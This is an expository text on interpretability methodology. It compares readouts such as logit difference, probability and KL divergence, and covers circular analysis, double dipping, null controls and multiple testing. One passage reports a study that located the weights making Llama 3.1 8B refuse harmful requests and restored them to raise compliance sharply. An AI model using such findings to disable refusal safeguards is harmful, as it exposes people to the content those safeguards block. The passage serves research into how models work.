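Suppose a model is completing a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary, and the only possible next tokens are "Mary", "John" and "the". One hidden feature signals that a name comes next and adds 3 to the logits of both names. Another signals that the name is Mary and adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" only.

| | Both features intact | Name feature ablated | Mary feature ablated |
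|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of Mary, John, the | 4, 2, 2 | 1, −1, 2 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Change in logit of Mary | – | −3 | −1 |
| Change in log-probability of Mary | – | −1.11 | −0.31 |
| Change in probability of Mary | – | −0.53 | −0.21 |
| Change in Mary minus John | – | 0 | −1 |
| Top answer | Mary | the | Mary |
| KL divergence from intact output | – | 0.79 | 0.10 |

The name feature matters more than three times as much as the Mary feature when we measure log-probability, but not at all when we measure logit difference, because it helps Mary and John equally. Logit difference is therefore the better measure of how the model chooses between the two names. But if we want to know why the model writes "Mary" rather than anything else, a score of zero for the name feature would be badly wrong.

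### Cross-entropy and the logit difference

In terms of logits, the cross-entropy loss for a reference token t is

CE(t) = −ln p_t = −z_t + ln Σ_k e^(z_k)

The last term is the same for every reference token, because it adds up the whole vocabulary. It therefore cancels when we subtract the loss for "Mary" from the loss for "John":

CE(John) − CE(Mary) = z_Mary − z_John

With both features intact, the losses are 2.24 for "John" and 0.24 for "Mary". Their difference is 2, which equals the logit difference, 4 − 2. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) note this equality in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of why language models miscount letters. The loss for "Mary" alone, unlike the difference, depends on every logit, so it responds to the name feature.

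The same algebra gives the odds between two answers, since p_y / p_w = e^(z_y − z_w). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 between the right and wrong names, so the model gave the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one.

Logit differences also suit the way transformers work. Apart from a normalisation step, the logits are weighted sums of what the components add to the residual stream. A component that adds +1 in favour of "Mary" contributes about 1 to the logit difference regardless of what the other components add, whereas its contribution to the probability depends on all of them. This applies only to a component's direct effect on the output, since later layers may process what it adds in non-linear ways.

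Some questions have more than two plausible answers, or several correct ones. When Datta and colleagues asked models to count letters, almost all the probability was on 1, 2 and 3, so they subtracted the average logit of the two most likely wrong answers from the logit of the right one. If a prompt asks for a year after 1732 and supplies the "17", every ending above 32 is correct. For such tasks, *Beyond Patching* (2026) subtracts the total probability of the wrong endings from the total probability of the correct ones. Probabilities are convenient here because adding them gives the chance that the model produces any one of those endings, which isn't true of logits.

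### What researchers recommended for patching

Much of the current preference for logit differences goes back to Zhang and Nanda, who in 2023 compared readouts for activation patching. They measured how much of the clean run's logit difference (LD) a patch restored:

restored share = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

One of their experiments involved two attention heads in GPT-2 small that push the model away from the correct name. They called a head important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they measured probability, they missed one of the two. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The cutoff was −0.027, and the missed head's effect was −0.022. With a stronger corruption, which replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability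 was 0.0005. They then missed both heads when they measured probability, but still found them when they measured the logit difference.

The choice of readout also affected where GPT-2 XL seemed to recall facts. Earlier work had pointed to the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of patching at this token by the total effect of patching at the subject's middle tokens. When they corrupted prompts by replacing the subject, the ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect with probability, but the middle tokens did with logit difference.

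They recommended the logit difference for locating the components behind a behaviour, considered KL divergence reasonable too, and advised against probability. A year later, Heimersheim and Nanda suggested computing several readouts, since this takes little compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when they conflict. They thought accuracy could be useful for confirming a finished hypothesis, when it may be enough to check whether the model still gets the answer right.

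The logit difference also has a serious weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda point out. It can rise because the model has become less likely to give the wrong answer, even if it has become no more likely to give the right one. Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and a patch damages the model so badly that all of its tens of thousands of tokens become equally likely. The difference is now 0, so by the formula above the patch has restored half of the behaviour. Recording each answer's log-probability as well would show the problem.

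Datta and colleagues used the logit difference for patching, because probabilities drop so quickly once a token becomes an unlikely answer that small changes in its logit produce noisy scores. To describe how the models came to favor a wrong count near the output, they used the probability of the model's actual answer minus that of the correct one. They found components in the last layers that suppressed the correct count. Accuracy would have been a poor guide to which components helped and which hurt, because the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing.

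### How much the choice changes a ranking

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used integrated gradients to score how much each prompt token contributed to the model's answer, for 120 questions and one model, OLMoE-1B-7B. Nguyen varied only whether the scores explained the answer token's logit, log-probability or probability.

| Readouts compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five tokens |
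|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

These are scores of prompt tokens, not of hidden features, so the figures may be different for features. But the reason for the disagreement applies to both. If ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to whatever we are scoring, then

∇ ln p_y = ∇z_y − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k

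∇p_y = p_y ∇ ln p_y

The gradient of an output's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. A feature that raises every logit equally will therefore score highly when the target is the logit and zero when it is the log-probability.

The correlation between probability and log-probability is low even though the second line shows that, at any single point, one gradient is a positive multiple of the other, so both should rank the tokens identically. This can happen because integrated gradients averages over a path from a blank input to the real one, and p_y changes along the way. Explaining the probability gives extra weight to the points where p_y is already high. Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error. Integrated gradients should add up to the total change in the readout, but in a test on 60 questions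 with this model, the sum was off by a median of 47% even with 200 steps.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested readouts on the model's internal components. Their method learns to rank these components. At each training step, it keeps a randomly chosen number of the top-ranked components, mostly replaces the others with their values from a different input, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original answer. They trained it with several losses on ten tasks and scored the results in two ways.

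| Training loss | Score based on logit difference | Score based on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Soft accuracy | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.52 |

(Soft accuracy is the logit difference passed through a smooth curve that levels off at 0 and 1.) Arora and colleagues conclude that logit difference generally seems to be the best loss. Logit difference clearly does best in the first column, but the score there is the logit difference divided by the full model's and averaged over different numbers of kept components, so a ranking trained to maximise logit difference should do well on it.

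It is also unclear whether a higher score is better. We would get a score of about 1 if the kept components always reproduced the full model's logit difference. At 1.67, they produce a considerably larger logit difference in favor of the original answer than the full model does. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, the score was 3.29. The KL-trained ranking comes closest to 1, though Arora and colleagues warn that values above and below 1 can cancel out in the average.

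The second column measures how often the original answer still beats the alternative, with more weight on small sets of components. The four losses are practically tied on this measure. Both scores compare only two answers, so neither measures how well the KL-trained ranking preserves the rest of the output, which is the main reason to use KL divergence. The comparison therefore supports logit difference as a training loss when we want the largest possible margin between two given answers. It doesn't show that logit difference finds the components that best explain the full model.

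### One token or the whole answer

All of these readouts concern one token, but a chatbot's answer may be hundreds of tokens long. The simplest approach is to score only the next token. In a study of refusal, this might be the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the reply. This score takes one run and gives useful gradients, but "I" can begin either a refusal ("I can't help with that") or an agreement ("I can help with that").

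The alternative is to score the whole answer. A language model's probability for an answer y₁, …, y_T to a prompt x is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the logarithms add up:

ln p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = Σ_t ln p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1))

Suppose a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and ablating a feature lowers the second to 0.1. Measuring only the first token would miss this effect, but the log-probability of the whole answer falls by ln 5, or about 1.61. Each extra token adds a negative term, so longer answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities. Researchers often divide the total by the number of tokens when they compare answers of different lengths.

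Nguyen uses a translation to show that explaining one token is different from explaining the whole output. A model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If we ask what explains the token "noir", the explanation can include "Le chien est", because those words are also input by that point. Their influence is easy to mistake for an effect of the prompt. If we ask what in the prompt explains the whole translation, the explanation can include only the prompt's words.

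A researcher who wants to score a whole answer after an intervention can either calculate the original answer's new probability or let the altered model write a new answer. Nguyen points out that generating a new answer changes what is measured. Suppose an ablation turns "I can't help with that" into "I'm unable to assist". The original wording becomes much less likely, so the feature gets a high score by the first method, even though the model still refuses. To measure refusal, we need to judge the new answers.

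Arora and colleagues used another language model's ratings of answers as the training signal to find which weights make Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmful requests. They used reinforcement learning because gradients can't be computed through a judge's ratings of sampled text. Restoring 1% of the weights to their values from before the model was trained to follow instructions raised the compliance rating from 2.6 to 84.0 out of 100. Training on a judge's ratings may raise the ratings without changing the behavior they are meant to measure, but a separate test also showed compliance rising from 27.1% to 99.3%. The same kind of target would work for hidden features, although this study altered weights. This approach requires many generated answers, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the scores.

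### Features with a steady job but no fixed answer

Some features may support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, without favouring any particular word. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for such features among SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. They selected latents active on at least 90% of the prompts in tasks that involve copying, following made-up rules, matching words to labels, or translating.

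They then ablated one latent at a time and recorded the change in every logit. If Δᵢ is the list of changes on prompt i, the agreement across n prompts is the average cosine similarity

C = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_(i≠k) cos(Δᵢ, Δ_k)

A value near 1 means the latent pushes the output in the same direction every time. Hoang and colleagues also tested for other patterns, such as effects that vary along only a few directions. They examined 239 pairings of a latent with a task, across three SAEs and four tasks. In 159, the effects did not fit any of their categories. Of the remaining 80, 74 had diffuse effects, 3 had effects that varied along a few directions, and only 3 had effects in one fixed direction.

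In the task that matches words to labels, however, ablating nine of these latents together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine random latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The set is therefore important, but the experiment doesn't show that each latent in it is.

Hoang and colleagues' explanation is that copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising different logits. Their selection method also makes fixed directions less likely, since a latent that is active whatever the answer would often be harmful if it always pushed towards one word. But fixed directions were also rare among latents they selected for their role in naming the country a city is in. Only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data to analyse had one.

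The readout for a copying latent has to be defined relative to the correct answer on each prompt. Suppose ablating the latent lowers the logit of "apple" by 2 when the answer is "apple", and the logit of "car" by 2 when the answer is "car". If we measure the logit of "apple" minus the logit of "car" on both prompts, the effects are −2 and +2, which average to zero. If we measure the logit of the correct word minus the logit of the other word, the effect is −2 both times.

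## When the model's own output makes the analysis circular

Most of the experiments described so far altered a feature and recorded how the network's output changed. A common objection is that this is circular, because the network computed that output from those features. Some analyses are circular in this way and others are not, and comparing the network with the true labels instead does not fix the circular ones.

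### A perfect fit that had to happen

Let h be all the activations that the later layers read, and let g be the computation those layers perform. The objection has four steps.

1. The network computes its output from the hidden layer by a fixed rule, Ŷ = g(h).
2. A complete set of features for that layer therefore determines the output.
3. A flexible enough regression of the output on those features must then fit perfectly.
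4. A result that had to happen gives no reason to prefer one account of the features to another.

It follows that a perfect fit is no evidence that the features are meaningful, or that the network's answers are correct.

We can see this in the toy network by running it on all eight on-off combinations of a, b and c, then regressing the logit z on various features. R² is the share of the variation in z that the regression explains.

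| Features in the regression | Fitted formula for z | R² |
|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) and c | 4·max(a, b) + 2c − 1 | 1 |
| u = max(a, b) + c and v = max(a, b) − c | 3u + v − 1 | 1 |
| a, b and c | 2a + 2b + 2c | 0.75 |
| a, b, c and the product ab | 4a + 4b − 4ab + 2c − 1 | 1 |

The first regression recovers the network's weights, 4 and 2. Shuffling the true labels changes nothing in the table, because the labels never enter the calculation. The regression would recover random weights just as perfectly. A good fit also doesn't show that the features are sensible, since the arbitrary mixtures u and v fit as well as the originals. The third regression fits imperfectly only because a weighted sum can't represent a maximum.

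*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) defines a circular analysis as one that accepts a model because it passed a test it would almost always pass. The regression fits this definition if a researcher presents its R² as support for the features.

A good fit is even weaker evidence when there are many features. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, point out that a flat boundary in 100 dimensions can perfectly separate 100 data points into two groups, even if both groups come from the same distribution. SAEs often have far more latents than an experiment has prompts, so a regression on the latents may fit almost any target, including shuffled labels.

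A good fit to the model's own output is informative when the fit could have failed. SAE latents, for example, don't capture everything in an activation, so replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction could change the output. If the output barely changes, the result shows that the SAE kept most of what the later layers use, but not that any single latent has a clear meaning.

### Why an intervention can still be informative

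Suppose the toy network also computes a feature d that always equals c, but no later layer uses d. If d replaces c in the regression of z on max(a, b) and c, the coefficients are still 4 and 2, and R² is still 1. But setting d to zero has no effect on the logit, while setting c to zero lowers it by 2 whenever c is on. The regression and the ablation both use the model's own output as the target, but only the ablation shows that the logit depends on c and not on d.

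The fixed rule g makes the output depend on the layer as a whole, but how much it depends on any one feature can vary. Ablating one feature can therefore have no effect, as Bal found for most of the matching latents in a poorly trained SAE.

Some interventions have a guaranteed result. If a researcher copies a whole layer's activations from one input's run into another's, the output must match that of the input they were copied from, provided the later layers read nothing else. For instance, copying a, b and c from input 2 into the run on input 1 must change the logit from 3 to 1. Such a test can reveal a bug in the code, but not which feature matters.

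Many attribution methods likewise guarantee, in theory, that the features' scores add up to the total change in the output. This doesn't show that the method divided the total correctly. Nguyen's integrated-gradients scores for OLMoE often failed to add up, but they still ranked input tokens better than random orderings did on 91% of the model's answer tokens in a test that removed the top-ranked inputs first, and on 78% in a test that restored them first. The size of the error in the sum correlated only weakly with how well the scores ranked the tokens.

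Sani and colleagues give a philosophical reason for using the model's output as the target when the aim is to explain the model's behaviour. They follow the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that to explain something is to say how it would have been different if something else had changed. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, and not the reverse, although we could calculate either from the other. In the toy network, we can likewise calculate c from the output logit z, as c = (z − 4·max(a, b) + 1)/2. But overwriting c changes the logit, while overwriting the logit leaves c unchanged.

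Sani and colleagues' own method learns from observed data without intervening, so they have to assume that no feature determines another. The features c and d break this assumption. Researchers who can edit activations don't need to make the assumption.

The explanation should cover the network's mistakes as well as its successes. With a label-based target, the analysis instead measures whether a feature helps or hurts accuracy.

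Replacing the output with the true label wouldn't fix the regression either. If the network is right on every input, its answers and the labels are identical, so the regression is unchanged and still circular. If the network makes mistakes, the regression describes the data instead of the network. On the toy network's two original inputs, the regression would associate c with class 0, although the network uses c as evidence for class 1.

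### Choosing and testing features on the same data

Kriegeskorte and colleagues popularised the term "double dipping" for using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it. They demonstrated it with brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. Participants judged whether each object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The researchers used all of the scans to choose voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently between conditions. They then divided the scans into a training half and a test half, and tried to decode the task and the type of object from the chosen voxels.

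| Data | What they decoded | Voxels chosen with all the data | Voxels chosen independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans | Type of object | Above 90% | About 75% |
| Real scans | Task | Above 90% | Chance (50%) |
| Random numbers | Either | Similar to the real scans | Chance (50%) |

The test half had already been used to choose the voxels, although it looked separate from the training half. One of the two original findings was real but exaggerated, and the other disappeared. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one such analysis in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. The distortion may be small or may not affect a paper's main claim, so they didn't conclude that all of these papers were wrong.

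The same thing can happen with ablations. A network may give the same output every time it runs on a prompt, but a feature's effect varies between prompts, so its average depends on which prompts the researcher sampled. Suppose 1,000 latents all have a true average effect of zero, and sampling error gives each measured average a standard deviation of 1. The largest measured average will be about 3.2 on average. If the researcher measures that latent again on new prompts, the expected measurement is zero.

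Features with real effects also look stronger than they are. In another simulation by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, a brain region was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in D. They located the region by finding voxels more active in A than in D, then compared A with B in the same data. The difference was statistically significant in 20 of 100 simulations, when only about 5 were expected by chance.

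The simplest remedy is to choose features on one set of inputs and test them on another, as Guo and colleagues did. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, also suggest fixing the selection rule before seeing the data, or running the whole procedure on simulated noise. They stress that selecting features is acceptable if the selection would be statistically independent of the result if there were no real effect.

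### Passing a test by design

New data don't help if the features were bound to pass the test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics. Researchers often want to replace a complicated system with a few variables whose current values predict their future values. Mapping every state of the system to zero meets this requirement, because the next value is always zero. This empty model passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only for numerical reasons. It failed on all 129 when it also had to preserve certain measurements of the original system, chosen in advance.

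The same study examined SAE latents in two small Pythia language models. The researchers matched each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active, then kept the 150 latents with the strongest over-representation in each of four layers. These latents would pass any test based on over-representation because the researchers had selected them for it.

The researchers therefore ran a different test on text they had not used for the selection. They ablated each latent and calculated

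S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error

where ΔL_C is the increase in the model's loss at positions associated with the latent's token, and ΔL_other is the increase elsewhere. A latent passed if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. Of the 405 latents with enough data, 45% passed. Other latents with similar activity, tested on the same tokens, passed only 0.5% of the time. Over-representation is therefore a useful sign of a specific effect, but more than half of the latents that it picked out failed the ablation test.

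The latents that failed the test may still have an effect. To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers also used gradients to calculate directions that should strongly affect the token, then ablated them. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions and 40% of the chosen latents. In the larger model, the gradient directions often had the wrong effect, so the researchers couldn't use them to confirm that the test worked. Activating latents where they were normally inactive produced a specific effect for 65% of them, so the pass rate also depends on the intervention.

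This circularity is a particular risk when a method searches for features that maximise a score. For example, Arora and colleagues compared training losses using a score based on logit difference, and the comparison favoured logit difference as the loss. A second measure that the search did not use is better evidence. The same applies to circuits, where faithfulness scores can be higher for the worse of two circuits.

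### Labels that come from the model under study

If we label the toy network's two inputs with its own predictions, its measured accuracy is 100%, even though it was wrong about input 2. Any network would score 100% this way, so the score is not evidence of accuracy.

The problem is harder to spot when the labels stand for a concept. Suppose a researcher looking for a feature that represents harmful requests labels each prompt by whether the chatbot refused it. If the chatbot wrongly refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, that prompt will be labeled harmful. A direction that separates refused prompts from answered ones may predict refusal very well, but the researcher can't tell from this data whether it represents harm. To study harm, the researcher needs labels from another source, such as people who haven't seen the chatbot's answers.

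Labels from the model are the right choice when the question is what the model learned. In *False perfection in machine prediction*, Hagmann and Riezler (2021) fitted a generalised additive model to a neural network's predictions to find out which measurements the network used. This simple model adds up a separate curve for each measurement, so a researcher can see what each one contributes. The study also shows how true labels can be circular.

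### Labels that come from an input

The network in Hagmann and Riezler's study predicted a score for liver failure in intensive care patients. Doctors assign this score by a fixed rule from the level of bilirubin, a substance in the blood:

| Bilirubin | Liver score |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 | 0 |
| Above 1.2, up to 1.9 | 1 |
| Above 1.9, up to 5.9 | 2 |
| Above 5.9, up to 11.9 | 3 |
| Above 11.9 | 4 |

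The network's inputs included bilirubin, and it predicted the score correctly for 98.1% of the test measurements. It had relearned a rule that the doctors already knew. When Hagmann and Riezler fitted additive models to the true scores, bilirubin alone explained 100% of the variation. Four other measurements explained 26% without bilirubin, but their curves were flat at zero once bilirubin was included. Bilirubin also explained 99% of the variation in the network's own predictions.

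These two results make up Hagmann and Riezler's test for circularity. The researcher looks for the smallest set of inputs that explains the labels almost perfectly, then checks that every other input contributes nothing when added to that set. The test works only if the inputs examined include the measurement that defines the labels.

They found the same problem in a network that searched for earlier patents relevant to a new one. The data set defined relevance by citations and shared patent families, and the network received both as inputs. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false matches, was 100% on the test set. When they set the citation and family inputs to zero, the score fell to 0%. A network trained without these inputs reached 75.9%.

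The ablation here correctly showed that the first network depended on those inputs, and it could have shown otherwise, so it isn't circular. But it is circular to use the network's perfect score as evidence that the network can find relevant patents before anyone has recorded the citations. Similarly, a hidden feature that tracks bilirubin would have a large causal effect on the liver network's output and accuracy, but doctors would learn nothing new about liver failure from finding it.

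Hagmann and Riezler recommend that the inputs exclude any measurement that defines the label, and they want data set publishers to disclose such definitions. Testing the network on new patients isn't enough, because the same definition determines their labels too.

Rubinov makes a similar distinction between circular analyses of noise and circular analyses of knowledge. In double dipping, researchers mistake noise for a discovery, and new data usually expose the error. In a circular analysis of knowledge, they present something already known as a discovery, so new data will confirm it again. Rubinov estimates that this problem affected more than three thousand studies of brain networks in a decade. The remedy is to simulate data that match everything already known but are otherwise random, and check whether the supposed discovery still stands out against them. Ma and colleagues ran a similar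 check on SAE latents by inserting words such as "wait" into ordinary text.

### When a model reads its own words

The words a language model has already written become part of its input, as the translation example showed. Nguyen used integrated gradients on 120 short factual questions to see where the model's choice of each answer token came from.

| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
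| Formatting tokens of the chat template | 36% |
| The model's own answer so far | 29% |
| The user's question | 25% |
| The system prompt (the developer's instructions) | 10% |

The 29% is correct as a measure of what helped the model predict its next token. Nguyen's "self-attribution fallacy" is to treat it as a measure of how the prompt led to the response. For example, a chatbot might add a false claim when summarising a document. If most of the attribution falls on the words just before the claim, a developer could conclude that the document played no part and change how the chatbot generates text. But a confusing passage in the document may have caused both those words and the false claim.

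Nguyen's remedy is to hold the model's earlier words fixed and give credit only to the prompt. This changed the ranking of the prompt tokens as well as their total share. The rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.63, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so the shares could be quite different in longer responses. Holding the earlier words fixed also leaves out any influence the prompt had through those words, which a researcher can include by scoring the whole answer.

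Hidden features raise the same problem. A latent that becomes active after a chatbot has written "I can't help" may help the chatbot finish the sentence without having affected the decision to refuse. Ablating the latent only while the chatbot processes the prompt would test whether the latent contributed to that decision.

### Random networks and thousands of tests

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard analyses, they found voxels whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. A scan can contain around 100,000 voxels, so some will appear to respond by chance. Makin and Orban de Xivry recount that none of these voxels remained after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

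SAEs need the same correction. If a researcher tests all 24,576 latents of an SAE at the usual 5% level, and none has a real effect, about 1,229 will still pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that the usual ways of validating latents, including interventions, don't control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. It proposes knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that imitate their correlations with one another but have no connection of their own to the outcome. A latent counts as a discovery only if it clearly outperforms its copy.

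In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has a similar problem with untrained networks. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with the review's sentiment, and a probe predicted that sentiment better than chance. They also cite studies in which SAEs, circuits and more elaborate causal methods produced plausible explanations of random networks.

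A random network can pass such a test because it still transforms its input. Positive and negative reviews contain different words, which produce different activations even if the weights are random. Ablating a neuron can also have a real effect on a random network's output. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the method has found something the network learned in training.

Méloux and colleagues therefore suggest applying the same method to a trained network and to randomised versions of it, then checking whether the trained network's result stands out. For probes, this check removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced the size of others. They call it "a very low bar", and *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* supports this view. Its over-representation test rejected all 16 artificial latents it was tried on, but most of the real latents that passed then failed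 the ablation test.

Méloux and colleagues explain that the effect of a fully specified intervention has a single correct value, but that knowing this value does not establish that a component is *where* a mechanism is located. If two pathways can each produce the same behaviour, an experimenter may find either one.

Matched controls within the trained network can be a more demanding comparison than random weights. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses them to classify latents. A latent that correlates with a concept in one part of the data is only a candidate. It becomes a validated read-out if the correlation holds in separate data and is stronger than that of matched controls. The researchers call it causal only if intervening on it also has an effect that is large enough, exceeds that of the controls, and is specific to the concept.

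### Stopping when the result looks good

A researcher can also bias a result by checking it repeatedly and stopping as soon as it is favourable. A 95% confidence interval should miss the true value 5% of the time, but only if the researcher chose the sample size in advance. With ten equally spaced checks of normally distributed data, the chance that at least one interval misses rises to about 19%.

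Asiaee applies statistical methods that allow for repeated checks to interventions on networks. Suppose each test gives a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the original behaviour that a patch restores. For n tests planned in advance, a standard interval extends on either side of the average by

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted error rate. To make the interval valid at every check, Asiaee replaces δ with

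δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These smaller error rates add up to δ over all possible values of n. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 tests, the interval extends 0.043 on either side if the researcher checks the results only once, and 0.095 if they may stop at any time.

A narrower interval comes from treating the test as a series of bets. To test whether the true average is m, start with a capital of 1 and, after each score Bₜ, multiply it by

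1 + λₜ(Bₜ − m)

The researcher sets the size of the bet, λₜ, before seeing the score. If the true average is m, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So the researcher can check after every test and reject m at the 5% level as soon as the capital reaches 20. For example, if every score is 0.97 and the bet is always 0.5, the capital grows by 3.5% per test when testing m = 0.9, and passes 20 after 88 tests.

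Asiaee used this method on a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, for the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The method needed 102 tests to establish that restoring the circuit recovers at least 90% of the original behaviour on average, compared with 1,875 tests for the simpler interval.

Allowing a test to stop early doesn't correct for picking the best of many components. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates, so that with 100 candidates each has to pass at 0.05% instead of 5%. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera (2026) instead combines betting-based evidence with control of the false discovery rate. Khera compared runs with and without each of 89 candidate latents on the same name task and found six that the model needed. Five of these already had published descriptions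 that fit the task. The knockoff method found none in the same data, possibly because Khera's version assumed that the latents were normally distributed, which is a poor fit for latents that are usually zero.

Asiaee points out that these methods only make the estimate reliable. They don't show that the researcher chose a suitable score, or that the proposed circuit is the mechanism.

### A short test for circularity

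Four questions will catch most of these problems.

1. What result would have counted against the claim, and could the experiment have produced it?
2. Would the claim still pass if we replaced its subject with something irrelevant? For a claim about what a feature does, this might be an unused feature such as d. For a claim about what training taught the network, it would be a network with random weights.
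3. Did the same inputs, or the same score, serve both to choose the features and to test them?
4. Did the labels come from the model's own answers, or from one of its inputs?

Answering yes to the last question is a problem only if the claim is about accuracy or about the world. Similarly, shuffling the true labels is a fair test of a claim about accuracy, but not of the claim that c affects the logit, which should still hold after the labels are shuffled.

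A single study can contain both circular and sound results. Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured how well their latent separated GPT-2's failures from its successes on the same sentences they had used to find it, so the gap they reported is probably too large. But the search did not guarantee how ablating the latent would affect accuracy, so the ablation did test whether removing it would repair the errors.

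## Scoring features one at a time and scoring them together

On input 1 of the toy network, ablating a or b alone leaves the logit at 3, because the other is still on. Ablating both lowers it to −1. A researcher who tests one feature at a time will give a and b scores of zero, even though together they supply all the evidence for class 1.

Single-feature scores can also be too high. Suppose the network multiplied the two features, so that z = 4ab − 1. The logit on this input would again be 3. Ablating either feature alone would lower it by 4, and so would ablating both. The two single-feature scores would add up to 8, twice the effect of ablating both features together.

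### Redundancy, synergy and cancellation

Let E(S) be the fall in the readout when a researcher ablates every feature in the set S. The interaction between two features is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

I(a, b) = E(a and b) − E(a) − E(b)

The table gives these quantities for four small networks, each with a = b = 1.

| Logit | Ablate a | Ablate b | Sum | Ablate both | Interaction |
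|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + 2b − 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4·max(a, b) − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| 4ab − 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| 5a − 4b − 1 | 5 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, the effect of removing both features is the sum of their separate effects. The second shows redundancy. Either feature can substitute for the other, so removing both has a larger effect than that sum. The third shows synergy. The features affect the output only in combination, so removing either one has the same effect as removing both. The last shows cancellation, where the two features have large effects in opposite directions and removing both changes little.

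The signs reverse if the researcher switches features on instead of off. If both features start out ablated, restoring a or b alone raises the second network's logit by 4, and restoring both also raises it by 4, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the individual effects. Papers don't always distinguish the two cases, so "redundancy" can refer to opposite results.

Interactions also occur in trained models. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) calculates the same difference for an attention head and an MLP block in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and reports that it was non-negligible in all three cases measured.

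### When either cause would have been enough

Ablation relies on the idea that C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this idea to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis and explains two ways it can mislead interpretability researchers.

The first is overdetermination. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so by this test neither rock broke it. Something similar happens in a network when two neurons push a third towards its maximum. Suppose the third neuron's activation is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and each of the other two adds 5 to s. Ablating one lowers the activation by 0.007, while ablating both lowers it by 0.5.

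The two neurons may represent different things. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help predict the names of countries. They may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but more varied questions could show that they differ.

In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Billy's rock has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. The equivalent in a network is a backup component that has an effect only after the main one is removed. Mueller says that ordinary ablation would find the main component and miss the backup. This is true if the backup is imperfect, because removing the main component then does some damage. If the backup is perfect, ablation would miss both, because removing either one alone would change nothing.

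In another example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling downhill, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker, who would have been in no danger without it. Similarly, a feature in a network can strongly affect a second feature that matters to the output, yet have little effect on the output itself.

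Mueller applied this point to Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier analysis had found an SAE latent for succession, the step from one number to the next, but no features that fed into it. Mueller changed the target from the model's output to that latent's activation and found latents earlier in the model for particular numbers and for lists of numbers. These help explain how the model activates the succession latent.

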